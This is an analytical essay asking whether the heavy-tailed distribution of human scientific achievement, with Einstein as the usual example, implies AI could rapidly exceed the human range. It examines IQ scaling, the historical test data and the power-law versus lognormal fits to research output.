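# Heavy-tailed human intelligence and whether AI capability could jump past the human range

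## The question and the concepts it needs

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how long AI systems would stay near the level of human experts before surpassing all humans. Many arguments that this period would be short assume that AI systems will help build their own successors. Another argument doesn't need that assumption and draws on the history of science instead. A few scientists have achieved far more than colleagues with similar brains and schooling, so some writers infer that the step from capable expert to far above every expert may also be small for a machine.

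Albert Einstein is the usual example. In little more than eight months of 1905, while working as a patent examiner in Bern, he finished five papers that changed three areas of physics. *Five papers that shook the world* (Chalmers, 2005) observes that most physicists never make even one discovery that later students have to learn. There is no obvious explanation in his brain, which weighed an unremarkable 1,230 grams at autopsy. *The cerebral cortex of Albert Einstein*, by Falk, Lepore and Noe, compared photographs of its surface with published descriptions of 85 other brains and found unusual features, including an unusual prefrontal cortex (the part behind the forehead), which it tentatively linked to his abilities. *Neuromythology of Einstein's Brain* (Hines, 2014) reviewed studies of the brain's cells and shape and concluded that they don't support the idea that its structure reflects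 his intellect. Part of the problem, according to Scientific American's *The Quest for Genius in Einstein's Brain*, is that anyone who takes enough measurements of any brain will find something odd, and one of the Einstein studies compared his brain with only five others.

The similarity between Einstein's brain and his colleagues' is partly an assumption, because the 85 brains came from general anatomical surveys, not from physicists, and photographs cannot show the fine connections between neurons. But Einstein did not have a brain several times larger than theirs or several times as many years to train it, and the argument about AI depends on little more than that.

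In the LessWrong post *Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable*, Towards Keeperhood (2024) argues that an AI system that matched the best scientists might pull far ahead of them after a minor change, even if it did no work on its own design. Towards Keeperhood gives Einstein as an example, arguing that he was only a bit better than the other leading physicists at seeing deep connections, yet accomplished much more, and that this was not because he had three times as much training. Towards Keeperhood still thinks self-improvement may well be the more important route to rapid gains.

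The human range on a given task is the span of performance from the weakest ordinary adult to the best person alive. A jump is a move from human-expert to far-beyond-human performance in months rather than years. The question is whether AI systems could make such a jump without recursive self-improvement.

### Setting recursive self-improvement aside

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems speeding up the development of better AI systems, which then speed it up further. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement broadly, to include research in which humans still do almost all of the work as well as research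 that AI does alone, and gains that soon fizzle out as well as gains that explode. Under this definition, "without recursive self-improvement" excludes every speed-up that AI labour gives to AI research, however small.

People can still buy more computing power, invent better training methods and build larger models, and an AI system can still do original physics or run a company. It would be a jump of the relevant kind if a new method carried a system from expert level to far above it within a few months, provided that human researchers had devised the method and not the system's predecessor.

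By late 2026 this condition has become a counterfactual. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a finding by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that by October 2026 the AI company Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with "substantial uncertainty", and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. If those figures are right, the pace would have risen by about a fifth without AI help, instead of doubling. Sceptics cited in *Iron Makes Iron* reply that Anthropic's spending on computing power has grown even faster.

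The loop is also far from complete. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its successors. But AI already contributes enough to complicate the evidence. Rates of progress from before about 2025 approximate what human researchers achieve by themselves, while rates from 2026 combine their work with AI's contribution. A sudden leap next year would not, on its own, confirm the inference from Einstein, because AI's contribution to research could have caused it.

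### Three claims in one argument

The inference also needs a distinction between ability and output. Ability is what a person or system can do on cognitive tasks. Output is what that person or system has achieved and others can count, such as papers, citations, discoveries or earnings. With the two apart, the argument turns out to contain three claims that writers often run together:

- A: Ability itself has a heavy tail. The most able people stand much further above everyone else than a bell curve would allow.
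- B: Output rises steeply with ability at the top, so that a small lead in ability brings a large lead in achievement.
- C: AI systems move quickly through that top stretch of ability.

*Rapid capability gain around supergenius level seems probable* contains all three. A appears in a heading about the "heavytail of human intelligence". B is the main thesis, that small changes in intelligence near Einstein's level make large changes in accomplishment. C is the warning to AI researchers that capabilities might "rapidly cascade" around genius level. The evidence given is Einstein's record, which is a record of output. How much we can infer about ability from output depends on the shapes of the two distributions.

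### Light and heavy tails

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation (SD), roughly the typical distance of a value from the mean. On a normal distribution, or bell curve, about 1 person in 6 lies more than 1 SD above the mean, and about 1 in 740 lies more than 3 SD above it. The curve's height is proportional to exp(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in SDs, so the height falls by a larger factor with each further SD. QuantEcon's online lecture *Heavy-Tailed Distributions* draws a million values from a normal distribution, and none lies as much as 5 SD from the mean. Human height is distributed in much the same way, so although the basketball player Sun Mingming is 2.32 metres tall, nobody is 20 metres tall.

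A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, or even under an exponential one, whose tail falls more slowly. Two heavy-tailed distributions matter for human achievement, the lognormal and the power law. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed. This happens when many independent factors multiply, so a person who is somewhat better on each factor ends up far ahead on the product. Under a power law, the chance of exceeding x is roughly proportional to x^(−α) for large values of x, where α is a positive number, so each doubling of x divides the chance by the same factor.

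The shape of the distribution matters mainly far above the median. If all three distributions have the same median, and their spreads are set so that about 1 in 6 people exceeds twice that median, they give similar shares of moderately successful people but different shares further out.

| Distribution | Above 2 times the median | Above 10 times | Above 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 in 6 | 1 in 9 billion billion | effectively nobody |
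| Lognormal | 1 in 6 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 65 billion |
| Power law (α about 1.66) | 1 in 6 | 1 in 90 | 1 in 4,100 |

If scientific output were normally distributed, a physicist with ten times the median number of important results would be virtually impossible. About one physicist in 90 would have such a record under the power law, and about one in 2,200 under the lognormal. Physicists with ten times the median are therefore about 25 times as common under the power law as under the lognormal, and those with a hundred times the median are about 16 million times as common.

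### What a jump requires

The lognormal row can also describe the output of people whose ability follows an ordinary bell curve. Suppose that each additional SD of ability doubles a person's output. The logarithm of output then rises linearly with ability, so output is lognormal and has exactly the figures in the table. Somebody 3.3 SD above the mean produces about ten times as much as the median person. In this population claim B is true and claim A is false, yet some people still achieve astonishing things. Such achievements therefore cannot show, by themselves, that ability has a heavy tail.

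A machine added to the same population might start at 3 SD above the human mean, the level of a good expert. At 10 SD, its output would have doubled seven times, to 128 times the expert's. If the machine gains an SD every month, it gets there in seven months, which is a jump by any standard. If it gains half an SD a year, it takes fourteen years, which is not a jump, even though output rises just as steeply with ability. These numbers are invented, but in general a jump requires claim C, the claim about speed.

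How much the speed matters depends on Claim B. If each SD added only 5% to output instead of doubling it, the machine that climbs seven SDs in seven months would leave the human range quickly but end up only about 40% more productive than the expert.

The argument for a jump does not require a heavy tail in ability, and a heavy tail can even work against a jump. If the best physicists are much further above the good ones than a bell curve suggests, a machine that gains ability at a given pace will take longer to get from the good ones to the best. Claim A supports the argument only indirectly, as evidence for C. If small differences between brains produce very large differences in ability, perhaps small changes to an AI system would do the same. That step from brains to machines needs its own defence, because a distribution of human ability shows how far apart people are but not how long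 anything would take to get from one person's level to another's.

The speed in claim C depends on how fast the inputs to AI grow and how much ability each increase in inputs adds near the top of the human range. The main inputs are computing power and better algorithms, which researchers often combine into a single measure called effective compute. In another forum post, *Why do people think intelligence will be easy*, the author expects by default that the ability gained from further investment falls steeply around and just beyond the level of the best humans. If so, even a tenfold increase in inputs would barely improve the system.

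*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* distinguishes between how much more capable than humans AI could become and how easily it could acquire that capability. On the second question, the paper finds no non-trivial lower bound on how long AI would take to reach a superhuman level. This leaves a jump past the human range possible but gives no reason to think one likely, because the missing bound reflects a lack of knowledge about how fast AI could progress.

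### Far beyond human, on which scale?

"Far beyond" describes a distance, so it needs a unit. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts Douglas Hofstadter's objection that he had drawn Einstein much too close to the "village idiot" on his scale of intelligence. They could hardly settle the matter, since the scale had no units. People who model the self-improvement loop face the same difficulty. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recent models often track how efficiently AI systems use computing power, partly because measuring intelligence is so "thorny", and so they describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour rather than in its intelligence.

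Test scores are a misleading measure of underlying ability, as a commenter on the post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* explains. Designers set the difficulty of a new test so that current systems neither fail it entirely nor master it immediately. As scores approach 100%, there is less left to gain, so progress on a fixed test slows near the end however the underlying ability is changing.

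Writers on the Einstein question mostly use three other scales: rank among people, SDs and output. Rank is the easiest to establish, since it only takes a contest, but the same gap in SDs can be a very different gap in rank. On a normal curve, moving up one SD from the mean takes a person past 2.7 billion of the world's 8 billion people. Towards Keeperhood compares a brain whose settings are a +5.4 SD draw with one at +6.4 SD. If ability tracked those settings exactly, that one-SD step would take a person from about 270th in the world to first. No rank is higher than first, so rank can show that a system has left the human range but not how far beyond it the system is.

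The SD scale continues past that point, but only in theory. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 8 billion people should be roughly 6.4 SD above the mean, and no human performance shows what 8 or 10 SD would look like. Output has no such ceiling, and it is what most people care about. But it also depends on circumstances, and a small lead can bring all the credit. Another commenter on Towards Keeperhood's post argues that Einstein found so much because he was somewhat ahead of everyone else while the physics was still undiscovered, which reveals little about his absolute ability. Edward Witten, a theoretical physicist whom Chalmers interviewed, thinks others would have reached a clear conception of special relativity within perhaps a decade.

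In the imaginary population where each SD doubles output, a system at 8 SD would rank first, as would a system at 6.5 SD. It would be 1.6 SD above the best living person, a smaller gap than that between an average adult and someone in the top 5%. Its output would be about three times that of the best living person and 256 times that of the median person.

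## How measured cognitive ability is distributed

IQ scores follow a bell curve closely, mainly because test-makers construct them that way. Their shape is therefore weak evidence against claim A, that ability itself has a heavy tail.

### How an IQ score is made

The earliest IQ scores were ratios, calculated by dividing a child's mental age by their actual age and multiplying by 100. A five-year-old who did as well as a typical ten-year-old therefore had an IQ of 200. According to *Developmental and Cognitive Characteristics of "High-Level Potentialities" (Highly Gifted) Children*, the German psychologist William Stern introduced this ratio in 1911. In the 1930s the American psychologist David Wechsler used statistical standardisation instead, as modern tests do.

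A modern test-maker gives the test to a norming sample, usually a few thousand people whose mix of ages and backgrounds resembles the population's. Suppose 97.7% of people of the same age score below 48 out of 60. On a normal curve, 97.7% of people fall below the point two standard deviations above the mean. The test-maker sets the mean at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so a raw score of 48 becomes an IQ of 130. The median raw score becomes 100, whatever it was. Some tests convert each subtest this way and then combine the results.

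This procedure would produce a bell curve for almost any quantity, because it keeps people's order but discards the distances between them. If economists ranked the world's 8 billion people by wealth and converted the ranks in the same way, the resulting "wealth quotients" would be normally distributed and the richest person alive would score about 195, even though wealth itself has a heavy tail.

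The zero of the IQ scale is arbitrary, so a person with an IQ of 150 isn't one and a half times as able as a person with an IQ of 100, just as 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as 10.

The British psychologist Cyril Burt complained about this circularity in *Is Intelligence Normally Distributed?* (1963). Edward Thorndike, the leading figure in educational measurement earlier in the century, had argued that intelligence would follow the normal curve exactly if psychologists measured it in "truly equal units". Burt wrote that when a distribution wasn't normal, Thorndike's followers concluded that the units weren't equal. Researchers can learn how ability is distributed only from scores that haven't already been fitted to the normal curve.

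### Burt's excess of high scores

Burt and his colleagues tested 4,665 children on British versions of the Stanford-Binet, an American test that still used ratio IQs in the editions he relied on. He excluded children whose low scores he attributed to illness, injury or upbringing, which left 4,523, and rescaled the remaining scores to a standard deviation of 15. This rescaling changes the spread of the scores but not the shape of their distribution.

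The distribution had a sharper peak than a normal curve and longer tails on both sides, and the lower tail was the longer of the two. The chi-squared statistic, which is higher when a curve fits worse, was 107.3 for the normal curve and 18.2 for Pearson's Type IV, a lopsided curve with longer tails. Burt extended the Type IV curve beyond his data and concluded that more than 12 times as many children had IQs over 160 as the normal curve implies. He also concluded that about 77 children per million had IQs of 175 or more, whereas officials had assumed 3 or 4.

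The officials' number is wrong if the SD is 15. An IQ of 175 is then 5 SD above the mean, which on a normal curve is 1 person in 3.5 million. Perhaps somebody turned "one in 3.5 million" into "3.5 per million". After this correction, Burt's estimate is about 270 times the normal-curve figure.

However, even at 77 per million, the expected number of children with an IQ of 175 in a sample of 4,523 is only about a third. The estimate therefore comes from the formula of the curve, which Burt had fitted almost entirely to children much nearer the average. Far enough from the average, a Type IV curve becomes a power law, and with Burt's constants the exponent α is about 11. This tail is much lighter than that of the power law with α of 1.66 in the earlier table, but taken literally it still gives the absurd result that the most able person in a population of 8 billion would have an IQ above 300.

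Burt also gathered counts of very bright children, which varied widely from place to place. In Oxford he found six children with scores equivalent to 175 or more among about 1,600, and nearly all of the six attended one preparatory school for the children of dons. In Liverpool he found none among nearly eight times as many children at public elementary schools.

His last estimate used no test. He counted about 75 eminent men among the 2.5 million born in the British Isles between 1801 and 1830 who reached the age of 45, then doubled the number to allow for talent wasted by poverty, which gave 60 per million. From records of their childhoods, he estimated that five of them, including John Stuart Mill and Lord Kelvin, had IQs of about 200. These must be ratio IQs, because on the modern scale only about 1 person in 76 billion has an IQ of 200. A more serious problem is that the method infers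 ability from achievement. It assumes that eminent people are eminent because of extreme ability, which is what someone defending claim A would need to show.

After Burt died in 1971, critics accused him of inventing data in his studies of twins. Historians still disagree about how much of the charge is true, so it would be unwise to rely much on his numbers alone. But American data that he cited show a similar, though weaker, departure from the normal curve. When psychologists standardised the 1937 Stanford-Binet on just under 3,000 children, the scores had an excess kurtosis (a measure of peakedness and tail weight that is zero for a normal curve) of about 0.3, compared with 0.9 in Burt's sample.

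Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected in a Normal Distribution?*, tested the common belief that gifted people are more numerous than the normal curve implies. They used ten large, representative datasets from six sources, and most contained about as many gifted people as expected, or fewer. This is better evidence than counts from particular schools, which may have a disproportionate number of academics' children. But programmes for the gifted commonly start at an IQ of around 130, so a finding about gifted people in general is weak evidence about people with an IQ of 175. Also, if a test-maker had already fitted the scores to a normal curve, that would partly explain why there was no excess.

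Part of this dispute may be about scales. Warne and his colleagues list Silverman, a psychologist of giftedness, among those who believe in the excess, and she recommends ratio IQs for finding exceptionally gifted children. Ratio IQs can be well above the highest modern scores, as Mill's is, so two psychologists using different scales could count the same children and disagree about how many are above 175.

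### The Scottish surveys

Scotland has the best data on the shape of the distribution because it tested nearly every child of a given age. On 1 June 1932, schools gave the same tests to 87,498 children born in 1921, over 95% of the total. *Population sex differences in IQ at age 11* (Deary, Thorpe and colleagues, 2003) describes the main test as a 45-minute paper of verbal, arithmetical and spatial questions with a maximum score of 76. A 1947 survey did the same for children born in 1936.

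Johnson, Carothers and Deary (2008), in *Sex Differences in Variability in General Intelligence*, found that the scores in both surveys departed substantially from a normal curve, but in the opposite direction to claim A. Scores varied less above the average than below it, and the most common score was about 105 when the mean was 100. They explain this as a mixture of two roughly normal groups. The large group reflects ordinary variation, and the small one consists of children with genetic or environmental conditions that cause intellectual disability, which lengthens the lower tail.

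The test itself probably caused some of the compression at the top. When Deary and colleagues converted the 1932 totals to IQs, the highest band ran only from 130 to 140. On a normal curve, about 300 of the 79,376 children in their analysis would have been above 140. Because the test didn't include much harder questions, a child who could have answered them would have landed in the same band as one who was merely very good. The surveys are strong evidence about the distribution up to about +2 SD but provide none about +4 SD.

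### Many small genetic effects

Genetics gives a reason, independent of any test, to expect a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 genetic variants affect a trait and everyone inherits one copy of each from each parent. Each copy is equally likely to be helpful or unhelpful, and every helpful copy adds the same small amount. An average person then has 1,000 helpful copies out of 2,000, and the SD is about 22 copies. By the central limit theorem, a sum of many small independent contributions is close to normal even if the contributions themselves are not. Someone at +4 SD has about 1,089 helpful copies, only 9% more than average, and is about as rare as the normal curve implies.

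Burt accepted this argument for genes of small effect, but he thought other genes had large effects. These would stretch both tails, and the lower one more, because a large change to a delicately balanced system is more likely to harm it than improve it. He seems to have been right about the lower tail. *Sex Differences in Variability for Cognitive Measures* attributes the excess of boys with intellectual disability to genes on the X chromosome, but notes that researchers know of no genes that would have a comparable effect at the high end. This agrees with the Scottish pattern of a stretched lower tail and an ordinary upper one.

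A more important weakness of the genetic argument here is that it assumes genetic effects add together. If each helpful gene variant instead multiplied ability by a small factor, ability would be lognormal. Taking logarithms would turn those multiplied effects into added ones, so the argument makes it plausible that ability is roughly normal on some scale, but it doesn't establish which scale or whether that scale matters.

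### Attempts at a ratio scale

Claim A would be easier to test on a scale with a true zero, such as seconds or kilograms, where "twice as much" has a meaning. Wechsler (1935) tried to use such scales in *The Range of Human Capacities*. According to William Stephenson's review, Wechsler searched some ninety studies of bodies and abilities, the largest covering nearly 100,000 people. For each, he took the 2nd and the 999th person in every 1,000 and divided the higher value by the lower.

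| Measure | 999th person divided by 2nd |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The ratios are small, and Wechsler inferred that people differ much less than they think. The top half of the range matters most for the Einstein question. If an average card-sorter is midway between the two extremes, the best in a thousand is about 1.4 times as good.

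Some ratios in the table aren't meaningful, though, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If psychologists had set the average IQ at 1,000 and kept the SD at 15, the best and worst in a thousand would differ by a factor of about 1.1, even though their abilities would differ just as much as they do now. The ratio for body temperature would likewise fall below 1.01 if doctors measured from absolute zero.

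Stephenson liked the book but made a related objection to its mental measures. On an intelligence test that University College London gave to about 400 students a year, the corresponding people scored 50 and 400, a ratio of 8. He added that a longer test would widen the gap, and that everything depends on what one takes as the "units of amount". The card-sorting ratio, by contrast, compares real speeds, but on a simple task that nearly everyone can do. It provides little evidence about work that most people cannot do at all.

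The bottom of the range is also a matter of choice. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues that on most tasks people are spread across the whole range from complete failure to world champion. The ratio of best to worst performance can then be made as large as one likes by choosing a low performer close enough to zero. Wechsler's cut-off at the 2nd person in a thousand avoids this, but he also excludes everyone above the 999th, where a heavy tail would show.

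Turkheimer observes in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* that Wechsler used "capacity" to mean what a person can do now, not the most that person could ever do. Wechsler's ratios therefore don't compare people's potential, and practice can change them. Most adults can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, while competitors in memory contests who have trained for years can repeat hundreds.

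Wechsler nonetheless accepted claim B and denied claim A, anticipating the argument from Einstein by almost ninety years. According to Stephenson, he held that a genius differs only slightly in capacity from a merely superior person, and that this slight difference leads to a vast difference in output.

Item-response theory takes another route. It places people and test questions on one scale by studying which people answer which questions correctly. In its simplest form, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, the chance that a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b is

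P(correct) = exp(θ − b) / (1 + exp(θ − b)).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One more unit of ability raises this to 73%, and three more units to 95%. On a question that the first person would answer correctly 5% of the time, someone three units better would succeed about half the time. On a question that the first person would almost never answer correctly, the better person is nearly 20 times as likely to succeed. The model does not require ability, θ, to follow a bell curve, so the shape of its distribution can be a finding rather than a convention.

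The equal steps on this scale come from the assumption that success follows this particular formula. A different formula with a suitably stretched ability scale would fit the same answers equally well. Even within this model, ability can naturally be expressed either as θ or as exp(θ), which is proportional to a person's odds of success on any given question. If θ is normal with an SD of 1.5 units (a value invented for convenience), a person at +4 SD is 6 units above average and has about 400 times the average person's odds. The same people with the same answers therefore have a bell curve of ability on the θ scale and a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution on the exp(θ) scale.

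### Four, five and six standard deviations

Whatever scale it uses, a test can measure extreme ability only if its makers have tested enough extremely able people. There are very few such people on a normal curve.

| Level | IQ | How rare | People alive above it | Expected in a sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 SD | 160 | 1 in 31,600 | 253,000 | 0.1 |
| +5 SD | 175 | 1 in 3.5 million | 2,300 | 0.0009 |
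| +6 SD | 190 | 1 in 1 billion | 8 | 0.000003 |

To find 100 people above +5 SD, a test-maker would have to test about 350 million. Fewer than 100 people exist above +6 SD. Without enough people at these levels to test, nobody can establish which raw score corresponds to an IQ of 190, or whether a question separates people at 175 from people at 190. Test-makers can still report such scores, but only by extending a curve, as Burt did.

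Psychologists can partly overcome test ceilings in children by giving gifted children tests designed for older ones. For example, a bright twelve-year-old who exhausts the questions for twelve-year-olds can try those for seventeen-year-olds. Raising the ceiling is one of the usual reasons for this practice, whose history Warne (2012) traces in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*. The method doesn't work for the most able adults because there is no older and abler population whose tests they could take.

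Small errors also grow large in the tail. Burt noted that the Californian cities where Lewis Terman searched for gifted children in the 1920s reportedly had a mean IQ 4 or 5 points above the American average, and that the SD on Terman's test was nearer 16 than 15. Those differences look trivial. Yet with a mean of 104.5 and an SD of 16, a perfectly normal curve yields about 21 children per million above IQ 170, compared with 1.5 per million for a mean of 100 and an SD of 15. That is a fourteenfold excess without any heavy tail. (It doesn't explain everything, since Burt put Terman's count at 300 to 600 per million.)

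Luck has a similar effect. Suppose a tenth of the variance in scores comes from chance, such as a good night's sleep or a lucky guess. Then 1 person in 31,600 scores above 160 on a given day, but only about 1 in 80,000 would average more than 160 over many attempts. Luck helped most of the people who score above 160 once.

### How well claim A stands up

Scores show little sign of a heavy upper tail within the range that tests measure well, up to perhaps +2 or +3 SD. The best samples have at most a modest excess of high scores, and the Scottish surveys have a shortage, which may be partly due to a low test ceiling. Beyond +4 SD, the data are consistent with either a normal curve or one with a moderately heavier tail. Additive genetics makes the normal curve the more reasonable guess there, but only on a scale where the genetic effects add.

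Claim A is also incomplete until its defenders name a scale for ability. If ability means IQ, the claim is false by construction. If it means the odds of solving a hard problem, the claim could easily be true, but then the definition of ability already includes much of the steepness that claim B attributes to the link between ability and output. Either way, test scores can't show that Einstein's ability was many times that of his colleagues. Anyone who believes it has to infer it from his achievements, as Burt did with his eminent Victorians.

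## How scientific output is distributed and what stretches its tail

Scientific output is easier to measure than ability because counts have a true zero. The counts are strong evidence that a small minority of scientists produces a large share of the science. They are much weaker evidence about ability, because several ordinary mechanisms turn small differences in ability into large differences in output, and some produce large differences in output even among equally able scientists.

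### Papers per scientist

In 1926 Alfred Lotka made the best-known early count of scientific output, which Coile (1977) describes in *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity*. He counted the publications of chemists listed in *Chemical Abstracts* between 1907 and 1916, and the contributions of physicists in a set of historical tables. About 60% of these people had made only one contribution, and the number who had made n contributions was about 1/n² of the number who had made one. Black (2004), in *Lotka's law*, gives the general form as 1/nᵃ, where a is often close to 2.

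With a equal to 2, about 61% of authors write one paper, 15% write two and 0.6% write exactly ten. About 6.4% write ten or more, and about 0.6% write a hundred or more. Raising the minimum number of papers tenfold therefore leaves about a tenth as many authors, so Lotka's law is a power law with α of about 1. Its tail is even heavier than that of the power law in the first section's table, which has an α of 1.66. Taken literally, Lotka's law implies an infinite average number of papers per author, so it must fail somewhere in the tail.

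Lotka's sample from *Chemical Abstracts* included only chemists who had published something. William Shockley instead studied the staff of research laboratories. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories* (1957), he reports that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others, a much wider spread than in how fast people run a mile or talk. He thought the publication rates were roughly lognormal. Salaries rose more slowly than output, so differences in pay understated differences in output.

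According to *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity* (Zener, 1968), more than a third of the staff in a typical laboratory published nothing in four years. A lognormal distribution cannot include zeros, because zero has no logarithm. Zener proposed that output is the product of three factors, which he interpreted as curiosity, intellectual tools and drive. Each factor is equally likely to take any value from zero up to some maximum, and people with a low product publish nothing in the period. The model fit Shockley's data very well. It also limits output, since a person with the maximum on all three factors produces only about 14 times as much as the median person. Zener (1970) conceded that Shockley's samples were too small to distinguish this model from a lognormal or a power law, neither of which has an upper limit.

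Paper counts are also a crude measure of achievement. *Productivity of a scientist*, a textbook chapter, reports that individual productivity stayed quite stable over the past century, based on an analysis of over 53 million authors. Scientists got computers and far better instruments in that time. If these helped them discover more, most of the increase must have been in what each paper contains.

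### The dispute about power laws

Psychologists who study work long assumed that job performance follows a bell curve. Some told managers to make their staff ratings fit a normal distribution, or removed the best salespeople from the data as outliers. As with IQ, a bell curve imposed on the data was not evidence that performance itself was normally distributed.

O'Boyle and Aguinis (2012), in *The Best and the Rest*, concluded that individual performance follows a power law. They used 198 samples of researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, 633,263 people in all, and excluded performance that only supervisors had rated. The largest of their five studies covered 490,185 researchers in 54 fields. For each field, they counted the articles each author published between January 2000 and June 2009 in the five journals with the highest impact factors. A power law fitted these counts better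 than a normal curve in all 54 fields, with an average chi-squared statistic of 23,888 against more than 44 trillion for the normal curve.

The comparison tested the power law only against a normal curve, which could not have fitted the data well. Every researcher in the sample had at least one article, and the average was about 1.9. A normal curve with enough spread to reach the most prolific authors would put many people below one article, and some below zero. Almost any lopsided curve, including a lognormal, would fit better. The power law also fitted badly in at least some fields. When a model is correct, its chi-squared should be about as large as the number of groups into which the data are sorted. The power law's figure was 23,888, although the average field had only about 9,000 researchers.

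Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014), in *On the Distribution of Job Performance*, replied that the extreme departures from normality may have come from the measures. They listed seven criteria a measure must meet before it can be used to infer the distribution of job performance, the first being that it reflects behaviour. The journal counts illustrate the problem, because they leave out every researcher who tried and failed to get into the top five journals, and an editor decides whether a piece of work counts.

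*How much does performance differ between people?*, a later review by Daniel and Todd, includes two of the bell-shaped examples that Beck and colleagues found, both of which are rates: the average time call-centre workers take to handle a call, and the points professional basketball players score per minute on court. A player's career total is his scoring rate multiplied by his total minutes on court. Coaches give better players more minutes, and better players also have longer careers, so the same players can have a thin-tailed scoring rate and a heavy-tailed career total. O'Boyle and Aguinis included many totals, so part of the disagreement is about whether "performance" should mean the rate or the total.

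### How much the top performers produce

Writing in 2021 with hiring in mind, Daniel and Todd collected figures from many fields on what share of the total comes from the top 10% and the top 1%, rather than arguing over what to call the distributions.

Daniel and Todd's figures for ordinary jobs need a correction. They come from a 1990 meta-analysis by Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch, who found that the SD of output was about 19% of the mean in low-complexity jobs such as mail carrier and 32% in medium-complexity jobs such as cook. Daniel and Todd calculated from this that the top 1% account for 3.0% and 3.7% of output. But the top 1% can hardly produce 3.7% if, as they also report, only 1 medium-complexity worker in 10,000 produces more than 2.2 times the median. Recalculating from the SDs gives exactly half the published shares, so their spreadsheet, which they warn they didn't check thoroughly,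 is probably off by a factor of two. The table uses the recalculated values.

| Output | Share of top 10% | Share of top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' equity in companies funded by Y Combinator | not given | over 80% |
| Weeks on the *New York Times* fiction list (authors with at least 6) | 68% | 46% |
| World income, 2005 | 60% | 21% |
| Citations to papers in *Nature* (authors with roughly above-average citations) | 51% | 26% |
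| Career citations, physicists with long careers | 34% | 7.2% |
| Career papers, physicists with long careers | 24% | 4.0% |
| Medium-complexity jobs (recalculated) | 16% | 1.8% |
| Low-complexity jobs (recalculated) | 13% | 1.5% |

Daniel and Todd remarked that the 4.0% for scientists' papers was hardly different from the 3.7% for cooks, but after the correction the scientists' share is more than twice the cooks'. Hunter and colleagues also found a wider spread in high-complexity jobs such as physician, where the SD was about 48% of the mean and the distribution didn't look normal. Output does seem to vary more between people in more complex work, although the most prolific 1% of career physicists still write only 4% of the papers.

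The rows aren't strictly comparable. Tails tend to be heavier in groups that have already been heavily selected, so the same measure can give very different shares for all authors and for authors in *Nature*. Some measures cannot have a heavy tail. The film website IMDb rates films from 1 to 10, so the best film could not score a thousand times as much as a mediocre one.

Several rows also come from curves fitted to the data, and the choice of curve matters most where there are fewest people. In the lognormal curve for physicists' career citations, the top 1 in 10 have at least 3.1 times the median and the top 1 in 100 at least 7.5 times, which is about 2.4 times as many. A power law through these two points would grow by that same factor with every further tenfold step in rarity, reaching about 18 times the median at 1 in 1,000 and 44 times at 1 in 10,000. The lognormal curve reaches 14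 and 25. The data cover 2,887 physicists, so only about three are in the top 1 in 1,000, and most samples of that size contain nobody at the 1 in 10,000 level, where the curves clearly separate. *80,000 Hours' How much do people differ in productivity?*, a careers-advice organisation's summary of the review, concludes that lognormal distributions usually seem to fit better, but that the data often can't show which curve is right.

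### Pilots, grant winners and medallists

A better test would compare the candidates directly. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis did this in 2026 in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, using five datasets. Three count the aerial victories of German fighter aces in the Second World War, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants won by American biologists from 1996 to 2016, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) grants won by American computer scientists over the same period. The other two score the Olympic medals of American swimmers and French fencers from 1896 to 2016, with 3 points for gold, 2 for silver and 1 for bronze. The datasets exclude scientists with a single grant and athletes with a single bronze.

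They compared three curves. They expected a lognormal, adapted to whole numbers, where the effects of skill multiply over many contests, and a power law where early winners go on to win almost everything. The third curve was a geometric distribution, which has a much thinner tail and arises when the chance of another success doesn't depend on how many successes a person already has.

To decide how much of each dataset to count as the tail, they fitted all three curves to the top 20% of people, then the top 25%, and so on up to 80%. They then generated many artificial datasets from each fitted curve and rejected the curve if fewer than 5% of these departed from it by at least as much as the real data did (a p-value below 0.05). The final comparison used the largest share of people for which the lognormal passed this test, provided at least 40 people remained. If more than one curve passed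 there, they chose the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, a score that falls with better fit and rises with extra parameters.

| Group | Median and highest total | People kept | Lognormal p | Power law p | Geometric p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter aces | 16 and 353 | 970 of 1,148 | 0.124 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| NIH biologists | 16 and 213 | 432 of 524 | 0.279 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| NSF computer scientists | 8 and 79 | 1,071 of 1,323 | 0.433 | 0.005 | 0.055 |
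| US swimmers | 4 and 77 | 223 of 446 | 0.129 | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| French fencers | 3 and 18 | 137 of 137 | 0.224 | 0.045 | 0.134 |

The lognormal fit best in all five groups. The power law failed the test of fit in all five, though only narrowly for the fencers. The geometric curve passed the test for the computer scientists and the fencers but had a worse Akaike score than the lognormal.

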